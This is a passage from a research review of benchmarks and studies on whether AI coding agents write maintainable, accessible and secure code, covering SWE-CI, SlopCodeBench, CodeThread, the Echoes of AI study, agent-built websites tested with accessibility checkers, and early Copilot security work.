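Even a perfect imitation of a maintainer would repeat the maintainer's mistakes. The security flaws in SusVibes all come from code that real projects once accepted. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding subtle faults in the merged versions. An agent helping with the audit also found a security hole in one project's code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

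METR warns that maintainers' standards may also change as agents write and review more of the code. Maintainers might become stricter because they have more patches to choose from, or more lenient because they don't have time to read them all.

Reviewers also have to predict how code will hold up. The club's duplicate date function matters only if someone changes the date format, and a reviewer can only guess whether that will happen. Django's maintainers had the code, the tests and years of experience when they merged `distinct()`, and they still had to remove it later.

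## The view that quality shows in later work on the code

Some researchers would judge all code by what happens after the merge, as Django's maintainers ended up judging `distinct()`. They measure maintainability by having a person or an agent make the next change and recording how well it goes.

The next change to the club's website might be a new date format. If a developer edits `format_date` but overlooks its duplicate, `nice_date`, a test of the new format will fail, making the problem caused by the duplicate visible.

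That extra work depends on which change comes next. If the club asks for a search by city instead, the duplicate adds no work, but the slow loop does, because the main database query doesn't include the city and the developer has to rewrite it. Researchers therefore have to decide which later changes to test, and they have done so in several ways.

### Four ways to change a requirement

Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, define the maintenance cost of a program as the expected effort of all its future changes, with distant changes counting for less. Nobody can simulate every possible future, so they try N alternative first changes and take the average:

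maintenance cost ≈ (effort of change 1 + … + effort of change N) / N

They judge effort by how much of the code has to change and whether the changed program works. Their benchmark, MaintainBench, takes short Python problems from five older benchmarks and alters each in up to four ways, which gives more than 500 problems. For a function that averages a list of numbers, the new requirement might be:

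- to rank several lists by their averages, using the old function
- to accept the numbers as text separated by commas
- to store the numbers in a dictionary, with a name for each
- to raise a particular error if the list is empty

GPT-4o drafted the new problems, solutions and tests, and experts corrected them until every solution passed.

Wang and colleagues also built a code-writing system, called MaintainCoder like the paper, in which some agents plan the program's structure before others write it. They report that its programs did up to 60% better than those from other methods on measures based on later changes to the code. Static metrics, by contrast, often contradicted one another. They tested their own system on their own benchmark, and the programs were so short that a bad design had little chance to cause trouble.

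### Twenty rounds of changes

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes its changes from the history of real projects. The paper uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects, with an average of 233 days and 71 commits between the versions in each pair. Agents start from the older version and have to make it pass the newer version's tests. The published release, which *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses, has 226 tasks.

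The work takes up to 20 rounds, each with three steps:

1. The scoring program runs the tests on the current code.
2. An "architect" agent studies the failures and writes up to five requirements in ordinary language.
3. A "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them.

After each round the code gets a score between −1 and 1. It is 0 if the code passes as many tests as it did at the start, 1 if it passes as many as the newer version, and −1 if the agents have broken everything that used to work. The overall result, EvoScore, is a weighted average:

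EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

Here aᵢ is the score after round i. If γ is 1, every round counts equally, and if it is 2, each round counts twice as much as the one before. The idea is that an agent that takes shortcuts will do well early on and struggle later. Take two made-up agents, one that starts fast and stalls and another that builds up slowly:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
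|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast starter | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Slow builder | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

As Chen, Xu and colleagues raised γ, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax fell in the rankings, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. Most of the 20 models broke at least one working test in more than three quarters of tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided this in more than half of tasks. All the models were available by early 2026, and each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones.

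A low score in the later rounds doesn't prove that the early code was bad. Chen, Xu and colleagues point out that agents tend to meet the easy requirements first, so the last rounds would be difficult even if the earlier code were perfect. The agents also start from a large project that people wrote, so most of the code they work on isn't their own. EvoScore is better evidence of how well an agent can keep a project going than of how maintainable the agent's code is.

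The study adds to the doubts about static metrics. On the tasks they solved, all 20 models scored worse than the human developers on the Maintainability Index, but 15 of them scored better on Pylint's measure of coding conventions. Improta and colleagues, by contrast, had found that AI models scored better than people on the index.

### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of inherited human code by having agents write each program from scratch. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the program it has written so far, but it never sees the tests or any record of its earlier reasoning. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to decide how to organise the code.

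One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches for patterns in the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version will have a lot to rewrite.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem without failing a test. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). This standard is strict because tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed all the core functionality tests at 66.8% of checkpoints. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

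Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other code in the program. A line that does both counts once. Structural erosion is meant to capture the habit of adding every new feature to a function that is already complicated. Each function first gets a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

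Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 16 lines each with a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have 3 × √16 = 12 each, or 120 together. Erosion is therefore 200/320, or 62.5%. If a developer splits the large function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less, erosion drops to zero.

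Erosion rose over the course of the problem in 77% of cases, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one of the clearest examples, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The first version used a standard library that accepts options typed as either `--role admin` or `--role=admin`. By the last version, the agent had replaced the library with its own code, which had two branches for each of seven options and no shared function for the repeated steps.

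### How human projects compare

Programs tend to get messier as they grow, whoever writes them, so Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects in the same way. They sampled up to 30 commits from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
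| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The difference in level between the agents' programs and human projects is large, and it holds for little-known human projects as well as famous ones. Projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub had about the same erosion as those with thousands. But verbosity also rose in most human projects, nearly as often as in the agents' programs.

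The rates of increase are harder to compare because the steps are different. For agents, each step is a checkpoint that adds a major feature to a young program, while for human projects it is the gap between two sampled commits, often in a mature codebase. A fairer comparison would have people work through the same 36 problems.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried telling the agents to write better code. One prompt warned against very large functions, needless checks, heavy nesting and similar faults. It reduced average erosion by 34% to 58% for the three OpenAI models tested, and verbosity by 27% to 36%. The code started out better but mostly still got worse at about the same rate as without the prompt. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The prompt also reduced the share of checkpoints at which GPT-5.5 passed every test, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

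### Does erosion make the next change harder?

If quality shows in later work, a measure of bad structure should predict trouble at the next checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues checked this, and their own measure did poorly:

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Structural erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |
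| Highest complexity of any function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion was almost unrelated to whether the next change worked, and only weakly related to how much the agent spent on it. Changing the complexity threshold or the formula for mass made little difference. Program length predicted both outcomes better, perhaps partly because the longest programs usually come late in a problem, when many old tests must still pass.

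Erosion does rise, but this may not matter much to an agent over a handful of checkpoints. A person might find a 240-line function much more of a nuisance. Erosion could also become a problem for agents after fifty changes rather than eight.

The share of checkpoints at which the agents passed all the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. This may simply be because the later specifications are more demanding. To separate the effect of bad code from that of difficult tasks, researchers need to give agents the same task on two versions of the code.

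### Turning one task into two

CodeThread does this. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, take an ordinary benchmark task and add a step before it:

1. **Empty the functions.** They delete the code inside the functions that the issue concerns, leaving only the functions' names and inputs.
2. **Write them again.** A language model describes what the missing code should do, and an agent writes it. The human version is just the project's original code.
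3. **Filter.** The agent's version must pass the tests of existing behaviour and fail the tests for the issue, as the original does.
4. **Resolve the issue.** An agent tackles the original issue twice, once on the human version and once on the agent's version. The benchmark's usual tests decide whether it succeeds.

An agent always writes the code in the second step, so a difference in resolve rate should come from the code written in the first. Patel and colleagues ran four models on tasks from four benchmarks, using the same model for both steps. The table shows how many percentage points the resolve rate changed when a model worked on its own code instead of human code. It includes only tasks that passed the filter for all four models. The last row uses the published rates to convert these changes into numbers of tasks.

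| | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| **Net change in tasks resolved** | **406** | **−25** | **0** | **−39** | **−25** |

The resolve rate fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points. Some changes amount to a single task, including Claude's gain on FeatBench and every change on SWE-bench Multilingual. The large drops on SWE-Bench Pro are more reliable. GPT-5 is the real exception to the decline, because its gains and losses cancel out exactly. The abstract of another version of the study, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, concludes that agent-written code "consistently" leads to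 more failures, which overstates these results.

The drop also varied by type of task. Averaged over the four models, it was 8.2 points for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 4.1 points for bug fixes.

Across all the tasks that each model completed, the agent succeeded on one version of the code and failed on the other in 454 cases. In 292 of these (64.3%), it succeeded on the human version. Each agent had only one attempt per version, so many of these cases may be ordinary variation between runs. But the split is too uneven to come from chance alone, which would divide the cases about equally.

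### A changed error check

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which version would win. Cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and Halstead volume didn't predict the winner, whether measured after the first step or the second. The number of lines after the first step didn't either.

What did help was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors. One such change was in a C function, `clusterManagerMoveSlot`, which returns zero to report a failure. In simplified form, with invented names for the details, the human version works like this:

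```c
if (!move_slot(source, target, slot, &err))
    return 0;
```

The agent's version treats some failures as harmless:

```c
if (!move_slot(source, target, slot, &err)) {
    if (!contains_known_phrase(err))
        return 0;
    print_error(err);
}
```

If the error message contains any of a set of phrases, the agent's function prints the message and continues without reporting the failed move to its caller. The existing tests didn't catch this. The agent didn't change the code while working on the follow-up issue, and the test for that issue failed.

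A change of this kind multiplied the odds that only the human version would succeed by 1.83 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, this would raise a 60% probability of that outcome to about 73%. A language model identified the changes, but a manual check confirmed its classification in 48 of 50 cases, and using a second model gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

This explains only a small part of the gap. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 cases in which the agent's first step behaved differently from the human code and only the human version led to success. The model traced the failing test to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%). In most of the rest, the failure had another cause, which the study didn't identify.

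A hidden failure also may not count as poor maintainability. The function does the wrong thing in some situations, and a test of the error case would have caught it. People who think good tests are enough could cite this result as support, because the follow-up work exposed a functional fault that the first tests had missed, rather than code that was hard to read or change.

### What the filter removes

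CodeThread's filter could bias the comparison in both directions. It drops tasks on which the agent's first step broke existing behaviour, which makes agent code look better than it is. It also drops tasks on which the agent's first step already fixed the issue, which counts against the agents because the human code still had the bug or lacked the feature. Patel and colleagues say that such early fixes are often accidental.

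They also say that the filter keeps a large majority of tasks, but their full results cover only about half of the 1,377 tasks for GLM 4.7 (704) and MiniMax M2.5 (754). Only 406 tasks remain when all four models have to pass the filter.

Human code has other advantages in this design. Developers wrote the follow-up issue and its tests with the original code in mind, so a different but reasonable choice in the first step can cause a failure later. The agent worked from a description that may have left out details of the original's behaviour. The agent may also have seen the original code in training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, which could make that code easier for it to extend.

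These points make it hard to say how much less maintainable agent code is. But the design does rule out the explanation that the later tasks were harder, which SWE-CI and SlopCodeBench can't do.

However, two steps is a short chain. The changed behaviour from the first step survived the second in 86% of the cases that Patel and colleagues examined, so such differences could accumulate over a longer series of changes. Nobody has yet run the controlled comparison over a long enough series to test this.

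### When people make the next change

All these benchmarks use an agent for the later work, whereas Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) used people in *Echoes of AI*. Their experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java website for finding recipes, about half of them with an AI assistant, and produced 76 solutions. In the second, 75 other developers each extended a randomly assigned solution without AI.

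| | Extending AI-assisted code | Extending code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| CodeHealth, out of 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |

CodeHealth is a static score from CodeScene, which sells code analysis and employs Borg. Test coverage is the share of lines that the tests run.

The group with AI-assisted code was faster, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. So the trial shows no sign that AI assistance made the code harder to extend, but it can't exclude a slowdown of about a fifth.

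The study by Borg and colleagues had too few participants to reliably detect anything but a large effect. They had calculated that the second phase needed 128 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75, the chance was about 57%, and for a small effect it was 17%. Many participants also took breaks, so Borg and colleagues had to replace many of the recorded times with the developers' own estimates. The second task may have been too easy to reveal bad design, since some participants said it took only a few lines of code.

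The larger problem is that the data are old. Borg and colleagues collected them between October 2024 and January 2025, when most of the AI group used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Those developers chose what to accept and could tidy it up before submitting. None of them handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, as many developers now do. The trial therefore provides evidence about people who write code with AI help, but little evidence about code that an agent writes alone.

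### Can a later agent stand in for a later person?

Patel and colleagues defend their use of agents on the grounds that developers increasingly use them to extend existing code. Using agents also makes the experiments affordable. The researchers would have liked to see how people cope with agent-written code, but that would have meant recruiting developers for hundreds of tasks in dozens of unfamiliar projects.

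Agents and people probably have trouble with different things. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds and doesn't get tired of repetition, which may be one reason why erosion predicted so little in SlopCodeBench. A person who runs into the changed error check might notice the problem and ask a colleague, whereas an agent may build on it without question. If so, tests with agents would understate the problems that long, repetitive code causes for people and overstate those caused by odd behaviour. A study in which people and agents extend the same code could settle this, even with a few dozen tasks.

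The result also depends on which agent does the later work. GPT-5 did as well on its own code as on human code, while GLM 4.7 lost 39 tasks. Since each model extended only its own code, the study can't show whether GPT-5 writes more maintainable code or copes better with bad code. Patel and colleagues could find out by having each model extend the others' code. A stronger agent next year might still make the same code look more maintainable, so researchers tracking progress should use the same agent for the later work each time.

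Projects also differ in who maintains the code. At StrongDM, nobody reads the code, so all that matters is how well the next agent can work with it. The club may rely on a volunteer who looks after the website at weekends, and tests with agents are at best indirect evidence of how well that person could work with the code.

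## How accessible agent-built websites are

Accessibility is a good attribute for comparing ways of measuring quality, because researchers can try several on the same website. A rule checker can inspect the pages, a script can use the site as a visitor would, and people with disabilities can report the problems they had using it.

### What the guidelines require

The four principles of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines are that content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, meaning able to work with current and future technology (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025, *AccessGuru*). Each success criterion under these principles has a level of A (the minimum), AA or AAA.

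Criterion 1.4.3, for example, sets a minimum contrast between text and its background:

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white has a contrast of 1.05/0.05, or 21. Text of ordinary size needs at least 4.5. The mid-grey #888888 has a luminance of about 0.246, so its contrast on white is 3.5 and it fails. The slightly darker #767676 just passes.

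### What a checker inspects

The best-known checker is axe-core, an open-source program from the company Deque. It checks each element of a page against its rules after the browser has run the page's scripts and applied its styles. It needs the finished page because a heading's colour, for instance, may come from a separate style file. On the club's search page, it would report the unlabelled search box.

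Checkers are good at finding missing or malformed code and low contrast, but poor at assessing meaning. Fathallah and colleagues point out that axe-core can confirm that an image has a text description, but not that the description fits the image. If the agent had labelled the club's search box "field", the page would pass, but a blind visitor would not know what to type.

Some tools flag the most obviously poor image descriptions. The organisation WebAIM checks a million home pages every year with its tool WAVE. WebAIM (2025) found that 13.4% of images with a description had a questionable one, such as "image" or a file name.

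Checkers also miss most problems with keyboard use. Many people can't use a mouse, so they move from one control to the next with the Tab key. A person usually has to test the page with a keyboard to find out whether the Tab key reaches every control in a sensible order.

### How much checkers miss

Deque estimated the coverage of axe-core in 2021 from more than 2,000 audits that combined automated and manual testing. Of nearly 295,000 issues, axe-core found 57.38%. However, it found issues under only 16 of the 50 success criteria at levels A and AA, and its coverage varied enormously:

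| Success criterion | Share of issues that axe-core found |
|---|---|
| The page declares its language | 91.8% |
| Images have text alternatives | 67.6% |
| Code reflects the page's structure | 45.2% |
| Everything works from the keyboard | 2.5% |
| Focus moves in a sensible order | 0% |
| The focused control is visibly marked | 0% |

Deque, which sells accessibility tools, wrote the report to dispute a common belief that automated tests cover only 20 to 30%. The report's higher figure depends on how common each kind of fault is. Contrast faults, which a program can detect by calculation, made up about 30% of all the issues.

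Other estimates are lower. According to the Web Almanac (2025), a comparison from the UK government's website team found that every popular checker detected fewer than half of the errors. Fathallah and colleagues ran an axe-based checker on 16 pages and asked GPT-4o to check the same pages for labels and descriptions that didn't make sense. The checker found 97 violations and GPT-4o found 104 more. The researchers confirmed the detections by hand but didn't list every fault on each page, so both methods may have missed some.

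These percentages also weight every issue equally. A "Save" button that keyboard users can't reach makes the form unusable for them, but it counts the same as a caption in pale grey.

### Ninety websites and three checkers

The most thorough test of coding agents so far is *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, November 2026). It had agents build three website projects: a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with interactive charts. The prompts listed the features and left the implementation to the agent. The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, and the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. With different levels of reasoning effort and some repeated runs, the agents produced 90 websites, 30 for each project.

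Many barriers appear only after a visitor opens a menu or fills in a form, so checking the first page isn't enough. The evaluation of each site had four steps:

1. **Journey.** Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a script that carries out typical tasks, such as creating a recipe and adding it to the weekly plan.
2. **Snapshots.** The script saves the state of the page at set points along the way.
3. **Checks.** Three checkers inspect each snapshot: axe-core, IBM's Equal Access Accessibility Checker and QualWeb.
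4. **Merging.** A program combines the three reports, so that an element counts once even if several checkers flag it.

The same journeys test whether the site works. The accessibility score is

score = 100 × (1 − (VP + CB) / 2)

where VP, the violation prevalence, is the share of elements with a violation, and CB, the criterion breadth, is the share of checkable success criteria that the site breaks at least once.

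Suppose a site has 500 elements, 80 of them faulty, and breaks 4 of the 40 criteria the checkers cover (40 is about what the study's averages imply). Then VP is 80/500 = 0.16 and CB is 4/40 = 0.10. Their average is 0.13, so the score is 100 × (1 − 0.13) = 87.

A site can score high and still have a serious barrier. If this site's only fault were a "Save" button that users can't reach with the keyboard, it would score 98.7, but keyboard users couldn't save anything.

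### No site without a violation

None of the 90 sites was fully accessible:

| | Average score | Faulty elements per site | Criteria broken per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 88.95 | 61.37 | 4.43 |
| Meal planner | 86.17 | 144.53 | 3.67 |
| Travel journal | 89.87 | 35.40 | 2.73 |
| **All sites** | **88.33** | **80.43** | **3.61** |

Eighty of the 90 sites passed every functional test, and Huq and colleagues found no association between how well a site worked and how accessible it was.

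Every site failed on contrast, with an average of 62.71 elements affected, or 78% of the elements with faults. Fixing them takes fewer changes than that, because one pale grey in a shared style can affect dozens of labels and a developer can correct it in one place, but the text stays hard to read until then.

Other faults varied with the type of site. Form fields lacked reliable names or labels on 27 of the 30 meal planners, as they did on the club's search page. Charts or other graphics had accessibility defects on 25 of the 30 travel journals. Keyboard users couldn't scroll part of the page on 18 of the catalogues. One catalogue had a button that displayed "EpochHistory, in context" but was named "Go to course catalog" in the code. The button might not respond to people who control a computer by voice, because they usually say the words they see.

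Huq and colleagues compared models and agents on 36 sites, which covered every pairing of agent and model at high reasoning effort. The model had a significant effect (p = 0.013). Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 92.85, DeepSeek 90.20, Qwen 89.19 and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.77. The three agents were within about a point of one another. Reasoning effort made no significant difference either, though with nine sites at each level the study could easily have missed a modest one. Three runs of the same configuration differed by 6.60 points on average.

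The ranking of models may not last. *The AI Model Accessibility Checker* (AIMAC), a benchmark from the GAAD Foundation and ServiceNow, tested 37 models by having each write 28 types of web page from prompts that didn't mention accessibility. In January 2026, OpenAI models took the top four places and Claude Opus 4.5 came 25th. The models were older, the task was a single page, and the scoring gives more weight to severe faults and less to repeated contrast faults.

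### Thinking about accessibility without checking it

The agents knew about accessibility. Huq and colleagues could read summaries of the reasoning for 81 of the 90 runs, and 39 of those (48.1%) mentioned accessibility at least once. On average, 38.30 of the 78.79 actions per site came in the final verification phase, when the agents checked their work. Yet no agent in any of the 90 runs carried out a check specific to accessibility, such as running axe-core or calculating a contrast ratio.

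The agents' reasoning about accessibility mostly concerned names for controls, page structure, text alternatives, keyboard access and visible focus. Contrast was not a main topic, though it failed everywhere. An agent can label a field while writing it, but it has to calculate the contrast to know whether a grey is dark enough. Mentioning accessibility more often was not significantly associated with a better score.

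### Giving agents an accessibility Skill

Huq and colleagues then tried giving the agents a Skill. A Skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can consult when a task calls for it. They found 3,658 distinct Skills for web accessibility on GitHub and chose two from the 50 most popular. One was a general guide to auditing a site, and the other contained three scripts for checking contrast. They edited both so that agents would use them after building a site, without being asked.

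They rebuilt 24 of the sites with each Skill, keeping the same project, agent, model and effort:

| | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with poor contrast | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional correctness | 97.44 | 78.43 | 94.27 |
| Runs with an accessibility check | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Tokens used, in millions | 2.84 | 4.36 | 4.01 |

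The general Skill raised the accessibility score by 4.07 points on average, with gains on 19 sites and losses on 5. The contrast Skill reduced contrast violations on 21 of the 24 sites. Neither Skill made any site fully accessible.

The general Skill also reduced functional correctness by 19.01 points, and by 30.56 on the meal planner, which had the longest list of features. This is much more than the variation between runs, which averaged 7.43 points. Huq and colleagues don't establish the cause, but the agents may have made repairs late in the run without testing the features again. A team that looked only at the accessibility score would have counted the general Skill as a success. The contrast Skill was a better trade-off, since it improved accessibility by a similar amount but reduced functional correctness by only 3.17 points.

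Some repairs created new barriers. Agents with the general Skill often gave controls longer, more descriptive screen-reader names that no longer contained the visible words, the same fault as on the "EpochHistory" button. These names help one group of users at the expense of another.

### What three blind testers found

Three blind testers, recruited from a mailing list for blind and visually impaired professionals, tried to complete the same tasks on six of the sites. For each project, they used one site built without a Skill and one built by the same configuration with the general Skill. The table lists the number of issues each tester reported.

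| | Elements flagged by checkers, no Skill | Issues reported, no Skill | Issues reported, general Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 10, 7, 5 | 9, 5, 6 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |

The travel journal had the most elements flagged by the checkers but the fewest issues reported by the testers. Poor contrast probably explains much of this difference, since it doesn't affect someone who can't see the text.

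On the meal planner, however, the checkers found violations of only two criteria, contrast and the naming of controls, yet one tester reported ten issues. Those must have come from badly named controls or from barriers that the checkers missed.

With the general Skill, the total number of reports fell from 38 to 32. Five of the nine comparisons improved, three stayed the same and one got worse. This is consistent with the modest rise in the automated score, but three testers are too few to measure the size of the effect. Huq and colleagues chose these sites from the quarter with the highest scores, so a typical site would probably have given the testers more trouble. They didn't recruit people with low vision, who could have judged how much the contrast faults matter.

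The testers also differed, reporting ten, seven and five issues on the same planner. Of the three methods, only human judgement measures what a disabled visitor experiences, but a single tester's judgement is unreliable.

### Repairing pages with feedback from a checker

Older models gained nothing from simply being told to write accessible code. Suh, Malek and colleagues (2025), in *Human or LLM?*, had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder rewrite interface code from ten open-source websites. One copy of the model summarised each block of the original code, and another wrote a new version from the summary alone. Suh and colleagues then calculated an inaccessibility rate: the number of elements with violations, divided by the number that could have had one. These are the results for GPT-4o:

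| | IBM's checker | QualWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Original human code | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| No mention of accessibility | 34.7% | 10.5% |
| Told to follow the guidelines | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Given good and bad examples | 44.9% | 11.8% |
| Told to review its own code | 38.1% | 11.2% |
| FeedA11y | 29.2% | 11.2% |

All three kinds of instruction made the code less accessible. The model added accessibility attributes where they conflicted with the rest of the page.

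FeedA11y, a method proposed by Suh and colleagues, starts with code written without accessibility instructions. A second model lists where the code violates one checker's rules, and the first model fixes only those violations. This cycle repeats up to three times. To keep the test fair, the final score is based on the other checker's rules. FeedA11y did best on IBM's checker, but on QualWeb it did slightly worse than GPT-4o without accessibility instructions.

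AccessGuru, by Fathallah and colleagues, repairs existing pages. A model corrects one violation at a time, the system checks the correction, and the model tries once more if a fault remains. If both attempts are worse than the original, the system keeps the original. With GPT-4, this reduced a severity-weighted violation score by 84%, or by 72% without the second attempt. The best earlier method reduced it by 50%. Two accessibility specialists accepted 53 of AccessGuru's 55 corrections to meaningless labels and descriptions.

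The 84% figure is inflated because the same axe-based checker guided and scored the repairs. AccessGuru also produces corrected fragments rather than a complete page, so the study couldn't show whether the repaired sites still worked. That gap is important because functional correctness dropped with the general Skill.

The gains from the Skills suggest that models have improved since these two studies, but repairs still cause new faults. In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026), an agent reduced the total number of violations but sometimes added empty labels or attributes that the element doesn't support.

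### Are human-made sites any better?

The experiment by Suh and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison between people and models, because both versions of the code had to produce the same pages. The models did better on average. GPT-4o's code had 49% fewer contrast problems than the human code and over 70% fewer problems with text alternatives. Its code did worse than the human code on ARIA, a set of attributes that tell assistive software what a control is and what state it is in.

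On IBM's checker, GPT-4o's code did better than the human code on six of the ten sites and worse on four. The Foundation and Flutter sites account for about four fifths of the average gap. Both models tested are also long obsolete.

Newer comparisons are less closely matched. In the *Education* category of AIMAC's benchmark, model-written pages averaged 12.2 violations, while WebAIM had found an average of 47.0 errors on real education home pages. In the *Government* category, the averages were 9.4 and 37.2. According to AIMAC, the two counts come from different checkers. Real home pages are also large, averaging 1,257 elements in 2025, and contain advertisements and years of additions that a newly generated page doesn't have.

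A comparison between WebAIM's figures and those for the 90 agent-built sites would be biased against the agents, because WebAIM runs one checker on one page, while Huq and colleagues ran three on every stage of a journey. The average home page had 51 errors in 2025 and, according to WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* (2026), 56.1 in 2026, while the agents' sites averaged 80.43 faulty elements.

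The old and new results seem to conflict on colour contrast. GPT-4o improved on human code in 2025, yet all 90 agent-built sites failed in 2026, compared with 79.1% of home pages in WebAIM's 2025 survey. The difference in task may explain this, since GPT-4o was rewriting parts of sites that already had a design, whereas the newer agents chose all the colours themselves.

None of these studies compares current agents with human developers building the same site from the same specification, so the 2025 result supports only the claim that models could rewrite parts of existing pages with somewhat fewer detectable faults. Surveys of real websites are also becoming less useful as a human baseline, because AI now writes part of those sites' code.

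## Whether AI-written code is worse than human code, and whether the gap is closing

A good human baseline is hard to find for the other attributes too. Part of the trouble is that arguments about the quality of AI-written code mix up three questions, each of which needs a different kind of study:

| Question | What a study has to do |
|---|---|
| Does AI-written code have flaws? | Inspect or attack the code |
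| Is it worse than what people write for the same task? | Give people and models the same task, or match similar pieces of code |
| Does a codebase get worse when its developers adopt an agent? | Follow projects before and after adoption, alongside similar projects that didn't adopt |

The club's search page has four flaws, so the answer to the first question is yes. But a volunteer might have written much the same page. If the agent also tidied up three older pages that month, the website as a whole may have improved.

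### Early warnings about security

In 2021 Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as developers typed. They gave it programming scenarios in which it is easy to introduce high-risk types of flaw, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable, as Kadam recounts. The figure is still widely quoted, but it doesn't show whether Copilot's code was worse than human code, because it includes no human attempts at the same scenarios.

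Two later studies compared code written by or with AI to code people wrote without it. Asare and colleagues had Copilot write parts of C and C++ programs where developers had once introduced a vulnerability. Copilot repeated the vulnerability more often than it wrote the corrected version, but it didn't fail every time, as the original developers had. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that other experiments on assisted developers had mixed results.

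The tools in these early studies are obsolete. Current agents still write working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks. Those tasks are too different from the scenarios used to test Copilot for us to tell from the two percentages whether generated code has become more secure.

### The same function from a person and a model

The most direct way to answer the second question is to have a model redo work a person has done. Improta and colleagues did this for the functions they collected, and ran Semgrep, a security scanner, on every version. The table shows the share of functions with at least one security warning. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C.

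| | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

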